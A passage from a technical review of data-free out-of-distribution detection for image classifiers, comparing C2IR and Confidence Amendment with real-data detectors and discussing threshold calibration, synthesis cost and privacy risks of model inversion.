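Using real means could raise C2IR's average on the three sets in the table by at most 1.1 points. On CIFAR-100, it could raise AUROC by up to 8.9 points and TNR by up to 41. The missing control with real means therefore matters most on CIFAR-100, the near-OOD set, where C2IR is weakest. If real means gave the same result there, the score would be causing the weakness, and better impressions wouldn't help. A much better result would show that the impressions were causing it.

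A second control would pool the impressions of all classes into one mean per channel. Impression means come from a different source than BN means and are also separate for each class, and the existing comparison doesn't show which difference helps. Repeating the test with several trained networks would also be useful, since Chen and colleagues give one figure per OOD set and no spread between runs.

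### Confidence Amendment with and without real images

The two versions of CA come closer to such a control, since only CA+ uses real images, but they also use different regularisers.

*Distilling the Unknown to Unveil Certainty* tests both versions on eight OOD sets per network. The table shows the average AUROC over all eight sets, over the two near-OOD sets, and over the six far-OOD sets.

| Network and training data | OOD sets | Frozen network's softmax | CA− | CA+ |
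|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | All | 90.7 | 93.6 | 95.8 |
| | Near | 88.0 | 89.1 | 92.6 |
| | Far | 91.6 | 95.1 | 96.8 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | All | 79.7 | 83.1 | 84.9 |
| | Near | 80.3 | 82.3 | 81.1 |
| | Far | 79.5 | 83.4 | 86.1 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | All | 82.1 | 86.9 | 87.3 |
| | Near | 76.0 | 78.1 | 75.3 |
| | Far | 84.1 | 89.8 | 91.3 |

Averaged over all sets, CA− achieves 58% of CA+'s improvement over the softmax score on CIFAR-10, 66% on CIFAR-100 and 91% on ImageNet. Real images help on far-OOD sets for all three networks, but on near-OOD sets they help only for CIFAR-10. For CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, CA− is better than CA+ on both near-OOD sets, so the rising averages do not simply mean that real images matter less as the task grows.

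The clearest case is SSB-hard, a near-OOD set for ImageNet with images from 980 other categories. CA− reaches 73.6% on it, while CA+ reaches only 68.8%, below the 72.1% of the frozen network's softmax score. CA− also beats CA+ on this set with a ResNet-101 and with a vision transformer, by more than four points on both. Most of the other detectors that use real ImageNet images also do worse than the softmax score here, and it isn't clear why. The small average gap on ImageNet combines a loss on far-OOD sets with a gain on near-OOD sets, so it is weak evidence that synthetic images are almost as good as real ones.

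Much of the gap on CIFAR-100 comes from MNIST's handwritten digits, where CA+ leads by 10.1 points. On the other seven sets, CA+ leads by only 0.6 points on average, and CA− does better on four of them.

The paper is not fully consistent about these averages. A separate table compares CA with methods that train on OOD examples, apparently on the same networks and sets. It lists 83.5% for CA− and 87.8% for CA+ on ImageNet, a gap of 4.4 points instead of 0.4. The CA+ figure matches the paper's ResNet-101 average, so it may come from the wrong network. The table also lists 83.5% for CA− and 85.2% for CA+ on CIFAR-100, and 96.0% for CA+ on CIFAR-10. The averages above are more reliable because they agree with the results for the individual OOD sets.

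The paper doesn't compare its method with C2IR. Both methods were tested on a CIFAR-10 network with CIFAR-100 and SVHN as OOD sets, so we can roughly compare their gains over the softmax score. C2IR gains 3.8 points on CIFAR-100 and 4.6 on SVHN with a ResNet-34, while CA− gains 1.0 and 3.5 with a ResNet-18. This favours C2IR, but Chen and colleagues tested it only on CIFAR-10 networks, whereas CA also has results for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet networks.

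### Resizing artefacts

Two of the three sets in C2IR's comparison with real-data detectors have a known defect. *CSI* (Tack, Mo and colleagues, 2020) found that the widely used resized versions of LSUN and ImageNet contain artefacts from an incorrect resizing procedure. Simple statistics of the input can reveal these artefacts, so a detector can score well without recognising the content. Tack and colleagues made corrected versions and tested several detectors on both. The AUROCs below use CIFAR-10 as the ID data.

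| Detector | LSUN: original | LSUN: corrected | ImageNet: original | ImageNet: corrected | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, ordinary training | 90.7 | 87.5 | 88.3 | 87.4 | 85.8 |
| Rotation prediction, no labels | 89.2 | 77.7 | 90.5 | 83.2 | 79.0 |
| CSI, no labels | 97.5 | 90.3 | 97.6 | 93.3 | 89.2 |
| CSI, with labels | 96.3 | 92.1 | 96.2 | 92.4 | 90.5 |

The softmax score loses one to three points on the corrected images. CSI, which trains a network to tell ordinary images from altered copies such as rotated ones, loses about four points with labels and four to seven without them. CSI's results on the corrected sets are much closer to its results on CIFAR-100.

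C2IR may also benefit from the artefacts, because its score includes the early layers. Sastry and Oore found that a network's early blocks were the most informative for their Gram detector in every combination they tested, and most of their OOD sets were resized photographs. If C2IR lost as much as CSI did, its 99% on the resized sets would fall to between 92% and 95%.

The softmax results in the C2IR and CA papers also suggest that the version of a dataset matters. On CIFAR-100 they are almost the same, at 87.3% and 87.2%. On Tiny ImageNet, the C2IR paper reports 94.9% for the resized version, while the CA paper reports 88.9%. The papers use different networks, but if that alone explained the gap, a similar gap would be likely on CIFAR-100.

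Zhang and colleagues leave both resized sets out of their benchmark. Without those sets, C2IR's average lead over the energy score remains just under three points. The comparison with real data is weakened more, because only SVHN is left, where C2IR scores 98.8% and the Mahalanobis detector scores 99.1%.

### A reference fitted to the test set

The Mahalanobis result also has a problem, because Lee and colleagues fitted separate layer weights for each OOD test set, using samples from that set. They tested on different images from the same set, but the detector could still learn to recognise that particular dataset.

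Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, measured how much a detector's result depends on having seen the OOD dataset it is tested on. They split every OOD set in half and fitted detectors in two ways. The usual way fits on one half of a set and tests on the other half. The stricter way tests on the same images but fits on all the other OOD sets instead. The drop in AUROC from the usual way to the stricter one measures the dependence.

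| What the detector fits | ImageNet: usual | ImageNet: stricter | CIFAR-100: usual | CIFAR-100: stricter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.1 | 89.1 | 80.8 | 80.8 |
| Weights for 4 summaries of the class distances | 89.5 | 88.3 | 82.2 | 79.6 |
| Weights for 8 summaries | 91.7 | 90.0 | 84.9 | 80.5 |
| A weight for every feature of the last layer | 98.9 | 91.7 | 94.5 | 74.7 |

In the last row, the detector appears to reach 94.5% on CIFAR-100, but with an unfamiliar OOD set it falls to 74.7%, six points below a score that requires no fitting.

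The Mahalanobis detector of Lee and colleagues fits only one weight per layer, so it is most similar to the second and third rows, where the drop is between 1.2 and 4.5 points. Lee and Kang didn't test CIFAR-10 networks, and the drop may be smaller for a result near 99%. But C2IR trails the Mahalanobis detector by only 0.6 points, so even a small drop in the Mahalanobis result would remove the difference. Sastry and Oore note that the Mahalanobis detector gets worse when its settings come from artificially altered images instead of real OOD samples.

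An operator who has training images but doesn't know what OOD inputs to expect could not reproduce the 99.4%. The Gram detector is a better reference for that operator because it doesn't use OOD samples, and it reached 99.7% on the same three sets.

Data-free detectors are not fitted to OOD images, but their designers still choose some settings. The CA paper, for example, compares values of the exponent $a$ and the chain length $T$ using the same kind of average over eight OOD sets as in its main results. In Lee and Kang's tests, tuning one constant on the test set inflated the AUROC by 0.5 points on ImageNet and 1.5 points on CIFAR-100, while choosing it on a separate validation set caused no inflation. CA−'s lead over the next-best data-free method is 1.0 to 1.9 points, so a small part of it could come from how the settings were chosen.

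### Real-data detectors in larger tests

The remaining gap is not easy to interpret, because the benchmark of Zhang and colleagues shows that real training images don't guarantee a good detector. The benchmark tests nearly 40 methods under the same conditions and tunes them on OOD images whose classes don't appear in the test sets. The CIFAR-10 results are averages over three trained ResNet-18 networks, and the ImageNet results are for a ResNet-50. All the detectors below except the first use real training images.

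| Detector | CIFAR-10: near | CIFAR-10: far | ImageNet: near | ImageNet: far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 88.0 | 90.7 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 84.2 | 89.7 | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Mahalanobis, several layers | 60.4 | 73.9 | 49.7 | 67.5 |
| Gram | 58.7 | 71.7 | 61.7 | 79.7 |
| Generalized ODIN | 89.1 | 95.5 | 70.8 | 85.5 |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.6 | 93.0 | 71.1 | 90.2 |

In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the Gram detector with real data averages 71.7% on far-OOD sets for CIFAR-10, below the 87.1% that Chen and colleagues obtained with impressions. Different OOD sets can explain part of this gap, since Zhang and colleagues use MNIST, SVHN, textures and scenes. But even if the detector had again reached 99.5% on SVHN, it would have averaged only 62% on the other three. Together, the network, the implementation and the OOD sets can therefore change a real-data detector's result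 by more than switching from real images to impressions did.

Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *BootOOD*, report similar figures for CIFAR-10: 52.6% and 69.7% for Gram, and 60.5% and 74.1% for Mahalanobis over several layers. They started from networks released with the benchmark, so this confirmation is only partly independent.

The two weakest detectors in the table are the most similar to C2IR, since both sum deviations from class statistics over several layers. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, using more layers greatly improved the Mahalanobis detector. In this table, the extra layers lower its AUROC by 24 points on near-OOD sets and 16 on far-OOD sets. Weights fitted to each OOD set could account for much of the earlier success. C2IR has no such weights, so it may have the same difficulty on a wider range of inputs.

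C2IR's published result on CIFAR-100 suggests, by contrast, that a detector without data could match the best of those that keep the training features. Its AUROC of 91.1% is slightly above the 90.6% of the nearest-neighbour detector, which scores highest in the benchmark among detectors that work on an already trained CIFAR-10 network. The comparison is rough because the benchmark's near-OOD average also includes Tiny ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues did not include C2IR, and neither did the CIFAR-10 comparison in *BootOOD*, so neither source shows whether the result holds up.

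The best detector also changes with the network. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, compared many scores on convolutional networks and transformers. On convolutional networks, scores based on the margin between classes did best on near-OOD images. Scores based on the geometry of the features became more competitive as the images grew less similar to the training data. They measured similarity with CLIP instead of sorting datasets by hand, which placed SVHN in a middle group for CIFAR networks. C2IR's strong result on SVHN may therefore be weak evidence of how well it detects inputs that are further away.

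Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier then predicted which scores would suit a new network, using eight measures of neural collapse and no OOD images. They trained the predictor on one architecture, VGG-13, and applied it to another, ResNet-18. Always using the best single score loses some performance relative to the ideal choice, and the predicted shortlists reduced that average loss by 55% to 80%. Three of the eight measures depend only on the final layer's weights, so an operator can compute them from a frozen network. The other five need features of the training images. An operator could estimate these five from impressions, but the impressions' lack of variety would make classes look more tightly grouped than they are, which could lead the predictor to select the wrong scores.

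## Running a data-free detector: thresholds, computing cost and privacy

AUROC measures how well a detector ranks inputs, but a detector in use has to accept or reject each one, which requires a threshold. The usual threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, so setting it requires knowing how ID inputs score. Chen and colleagues include a threshold in C2IR's decision rule but don't say how to choose it. They measured TNR at 95% TPR with real CIFAR-10 images, which an operator without data doesn't have.

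### A perfect ranking with a bad threshold

The obvious substitute, a threshold that accepts 95% of the impressions, tends to be too tight because impressions vary less than real images. It can reject many real ID images even when the detector scores every OOD input higher than every ID image. Suppose 20 impressions score 0.1, 0.2, ..., 2.0, 20 real ID images score 0.2, 0.4, ..., 4.0, and every OOD input scores 5. The AUROC is 100%, but a threshold of 1.9, which accepts 19 of the impressions, rejects 11 of the real images (55%). A threshold of 4.5 would make no mistakes, but there is no way to identify it from the impressions alone.

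Real training images reduce this problem but don't remove it. Balachandran (2026), in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, set thresholds on training data in 96 settings with images, text and documents, aiming to reject 10% of ID inputs. The detectors rejected 19.4% of new ID inputs on average. The spread of the features had changed from the training data to the new inputs, and correcting for a shift in the mean didn't help. A threshold set on impressions could be wrong because of the same change, and also because the impressions lack variety.

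Looking at the scores alone doesn't help much either. Begon and Geurts list quartiles for a DenseNet-121 trained on CIFAR-10. The table shows the range of scores for the middle half of the images.

| Score | CIFAR-10 test images | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| One minus maximum softmax | 0.000 to 0.003 | 0.014 to 0.339 |
| ANG | 0.267 to 0.391 | 0.479 to 0.657 |
| Sum of scores | −153.4 to −123.0 | −120.6 to −79.2 |

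An ANG threshold of 0.45 would separate most of these images, but an operator without data has no reason to prefer it to 0.3 or 0.6. With the sum of scores, a threshold of zero would accept at least three quarters of the Tiny ImageNet images, although zero seems a natural choice because the sum is scaled so that uniform noise averages zero.

### Setting the threshold after deployment

Begon and Geurts therefore recommend collecting inputs once the network is in use. If people can label some of them as ID or OOD, a few labels may be enough to set the threshold, since the score is a single number.

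Conformal prediction, a statistical method for calibrating predictions, shows how few. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, describe the standard rule. Given $n$ inputs known to be ID, compute for each new input $x$

$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \text{number of the } n \text{ inputs that score at least } S(x)}{n+1}$$

and flag $x$ if $p(x) \le \alpha$. If new ID inputs come from the same distribution as the $n$ known ones, the probability of a false alarm is at most $\alpha$.

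For $\alpha = 5\%$, the operator needs at least 19 ID inputs, because with 18 the smallest possible value of $p$ is 1/19, or 5.3%. With 19, the detector flags only inputs that score higher than all of them. The guarantee is an average over possible sets of ID inputs, so a particular set can still give a false-alarm rate above $\alpha$. The chance that the true rate exceeds 10% is about 14% with 19 inputs and about 2.5% with 99.

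Begon and Geurts see two options for setting a threshold without labels, both requiring assumptions about the OOD inputs. An operator who can guess what share of the traffic is OOD can flag that share of inputs, starting with the highest scores. With a guess of 5%, the detector flags 50 of 1,000 inputs. If only 10 are actually OOD, at least 40 of the alarms are false, and if 200 are, the detector misses at least 150 of them.

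The other option is to split the scores into two groups so that the variance within the groups is as small as possible. This works if the OOD inputs score far from the ID ones and their distribution is stable. If the traffic contains no OOD inputs and the ID scores follow a normal curve, this method splits them at the mean, and the detector flags half of the ID inputs.

### When early traffic already contains OOD inputs

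An operator could also treat the first inputs after deployment as if they were all ID. Suppose the threshold flags the highest 5% of the first 1,000 scores, and every OOD input scores higher than every ID input. The same threshold then has these effects:

| OOD inputs among the first 1,000 | ID inputs flagged | OOD inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | – |
| 30 | 2.1% | All |
| 100 | None | Half |

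OOD inputs in the data used to set the threshold push it up. The detector then raises fewer false alarms than intended, but it can miss OOD inputs even when it scores all of them above every normal input. Bashari and colleagues prove that this contamination reduces false alarms whenever outliers tend to score higher than normal inputs, and they observed the reduction on nine datasets.

Discarding the highest scores before setting the threshold can make the threshold too low, so that it rejects too many ID inputs. If 30 of 1,000 inputs are OOD and the operator discards the top 60, at least 30 ID inputs are discarded too. If the 60 include all the OOD inputs, a threshold that flags 5% of the remaining 940 rejects 77 of the 970 ID inputs, or 7.9%. Bashari and colleagues instead suggest labelling the highest-scoring inputs, for example 50 of them, and discarding only those that prove to be OOD.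 In this example, that would identify all 30 OOD inputs.

Both corrections assume that OOD inputs have high scores. DMS, the comparison with stored BN means, often gave photographs of scenes lower scores than CIFAR-10 images. If the first 1,000 inputs include 100 OOD inputs with low scores, the threshold flags 50 of the 900 ID inputs (5.6%), and checking the highest-scoring inputs finds none of the OOD ones.

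If high scores become more common in unlabelled traffic, the cause may be OOD inputs or a harmless change, such as a new camera. Balachandran proves that the two cases can produce identical traffic. A rule without labels must then treat them the same way, so limiting false alarms in one case means missing OOD inputs in the other. Suppose OOD inputs make up 5% of the traffic and resemble the most unusual tenth of ID inputs. If the rule may flag at most 10% of ID inputs even after a harmless change, it cannot catch more than 69% of the OOD inputs. Balachandran also gives a procedure for resetting a threshold on unlabelled traffic, but it uses stored ID data to estimate the OOD share, so it isn't data-free.

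Letting a detector learn continuously from its own decisions is even riskier. One detector in Balachandran's tests added the most anomalous-looking inputs to a store of OOD examples. When OOD inputs were rare and arrived in bursts, ID inputs came to make up over 90% of the store, and the AUROC fell by 16 points on average. Human feedback can prevent this. *ASAT* (2025) describes a system that adjusts its threshold as people label inputs. It doesn't need to know the OOD share in advance, but it assumes that this share stays constant.

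### What synthesis costs

At the settings that Yin and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, C2IR's 25,000 impressions need 98 batches of 256 images. Each batch takes 2,000 updates, which makes 196,000 in total, and each update needs a forward and a backward pass through the network. That is about four times the roughly 49,000 updates that Yin and colleagues use to train a new CIFAR-10 student network. Chen and colleagues don't report their running time, and they leave the efficiency of making the impressions to future work.

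ImageNet takes much more computing time. Yin and colleagues needed 2,800 hours on V100 graphics processors to make 215,000 images, or about 47 seconds per image. A multi-resolution scheme reduced the total to about 260 hours. It optimises each image at half its final width and height for 2,000 steps, enlarges it, and optimises it for another 1,000 steps, instead of running 20,000 steps at full size.

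The time grows in proportion to the number of images, which gives these estimates for the 1,000 ImageNet classes:

| Impressions per class | Total images | Full resolution | Multi-resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 2.5 million | 33,000 GPU-hours | 3,000 GPU-hours |
| 100 | 100,000 | 1,300 GPU-hours | 120 GPU-hours |

C2IR may not need 2,500 impressions per class. Using 100 would raise the random error in a class mean from a fiftieth to a tenth of the impressions' standard deviation, but on CIFAR-10 it would need only four batches and 8,000 updates. The effect on detection is untested.

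Confidence Amendment, the method in *Distilling the Unknown to Unveil Certainty*, needs about 50 million single-image updates to synthesize its images on CIFAR-10. C2IR needs about as many, at 2,000 steps for each of its 25,000 impressions. Confidence Amendment also trains a second network, which requires more computation.

Once the synthesis is done, C2IR adds very little computation to each prediction, so an operator who processes millions of inputs may hardly notice the total computation per input. However, the operator must repeat the synthesis whenever the owner retrains the network, because the impressions are specific to one set of weights.

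### What a network without its data still reveals

Privacy is one reason for withholding training data, but data-free detection works only because the network contains information about that data. Anyone who can read the weights can run the inversion, so the impressions and class means give that person no new information. They may give new information to someone who can only query the network, so an operator should protect them as carefully as the weights.

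How much an impression reveals depends on what its class represents. An impression of "bird" shows what birds have in common and identifies no one, but in some face-recognition networks each class is one person, so an impression of the class is a picture of that person. Inversion has been a privacy concern for years. Yin and colleagues trace one line of earlier work to an attack that recovered class images by gradient descent on the input.

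Impressions are not normally copies of training images. For the ImageNet class "handheld computer", Yin and colleagues compared synthetic images with their nearest neighbours in the network's feature space and found they differed. This was a visual check of one class, so it doesn't rule out copying elsewhere.

Recovering individual records usually takes more information than a finished network contains. *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* (Bouros and Liavas, 2026) studies federated learning, in which participants keep their data and send only gradients to a central server. For a single image, the gradient of a unit's weights in a fully connected layer is $\delta h$ and the gradient of its bias is $\delta$, where $h$ is the layer's input and $\delta$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the unit's output. Dividing the first by the second gives $h$ exactly,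 and in the first layer $h$ is the image itself. For a batch, the division gives a weighted combination of the inputs, which an attacker has to separate. Some gradient inversion attacks also use BN statistics to make the reconstructions more realistic, but the details of individual records come from the gradients, which an operator with only the finished weights doesn't have.

The stored BN means and variances probably contain little information about any single image. With batches of 128 and $\lambda = 0.9$, an image in the final batch contributes $0.1/128$, or about 0.08%, of each stored mean, and earlier images contribute less.

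Batch normalisation can still increase leakage from the network as a whole. Doan, Gu and Alouani (2026), in *Batch Normalization Amplifies Memorization and Privacy Risks*, compared networks trained with and without it using membership inference, an attack meant to determine whether a particular example was in the training data. On CIFAR-10 with 1% atypical images mixed in, the attack's AUC (the same measure as the AUROC) was at least 3 points higher on average for networks with batch normalisation, and at least 4 points higher with 5% atypical images.

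Doan and colleagues attribute this to how BN scales activations in training. A BN layer divides activations by their standard deviation $\sigma$, which ordinary images largely determine. In a batch of 256, even an activation five standard deviations from the mean accounts for only 10% of the variance. Unusual images that the network hasn't yet learned push up the layer's learned scale $\gamma$, so $\gamma/\sigma$ rises and the network fits those images faster. The attack tests the network's behaviour, not the stored means and variances, so the study doesn't show how much these statistics leak.

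Networks tend to memorise rare images most, and impressions tend to leave those images out. Harmless-looking impressions are therefore poor evidence that a network doesn't reveal private information about the people in its training data.

### Releasing class means or keeping a few images

An owner who still has the data could release class means with the network, which would make synthesis unnecessary. In *Prototype Fusion*, Gul, Elmahallawy and colleagues (2026) show how well a detector can work with such means. They pass a small labelled set of ID images through the frozen network. At each layer, they average each channel over its positions and scale the resulting vector to length 1. A class's prototype at that layer is the mean of its vectors, again scaled to length 1. For a new input, the detector takes the highest similarity to any prototype at each layer, averages these values over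 the layers, and subtracts the average from 1.

With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, this score reached an average AUROC of 95.0% over five OOD sets, compared with 90.8% for the maximum softmax probability and 89.0% for the energy score. The result supports using class means from several layers. It doesn't show how C2IR's own score would perform with real means because, unlike C2IR, this score keeps every channel separate and doesn't depend on the predicted class.

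The file of prototypes would be small for CIFAR-10. A ResNet-18 has four blocks with 64, 128, 256 and 512 channels, so ten classes need 9,600 numbers, compared with about 11 million weights. For ImageNet and a ResNet-50, the file would contain 3.8 million numbers, about 15% as many as the network has weights. The owner could also include a threshold measured on held-out images. Later changes in the inputs could still make this threshold wrong, but it would avoid the error caused by the impressions' lack of variety.

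A class mean reveals little about any one image if the class is large, since each of 5,000 images contributes only 0.02% to a plain average. But in a class of two, someone who has one image can calculate the other's features exactly from the mean, and inversion might then turn those features into an approximate picture. An owner should therefore withhold the means of very small classes or add noise to them.

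Keeping a small calibration set fully exposes the images in it, but the owner can choose images that people have agreed to share. The conformal threshold above can be set with as few as 99 images. Prototypes require labelled examples of every class, so a network with 1,000 classes needs a larger set.

Labels may be unnecessary with a strong general-purpose network. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, fit detectors to the features of frozen pretrained networks, using only unlabelled ID data. One detector measures Mahalanobis distance using a single mean and covariance for all the data. The other, ReSCOPED, trains a small diffusion model on the features and checks whether a new input's features are typical. With features from the vision network DINOv3-L, ReSCOPED reached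 an AUROC of 94.3% with CIFAR-100 as ID and CIFAR-10 as OOD. As the pretrained networks grew larger, the two detectors' performance became nearly equal.

ReSCOPED trains in two minutes on one graphics processor. With the language model Qwen3-4B, it added about 5.4 milliseconds per input. However, an operator whose own classifier is a small ResNet would also have to run DINOv3-L, and the detector would score inputs using DINOv3-L's features instead of the classifier's. The method also needs enough ID data to estimate a distribution. DINOv3-L produces 1,024 features per image, so a covariance matrix estimated from 100 images would be very unreliable. Unlabelled traffic could provide more data, but any OOD inputs in it would be counted as ID in the estimate.
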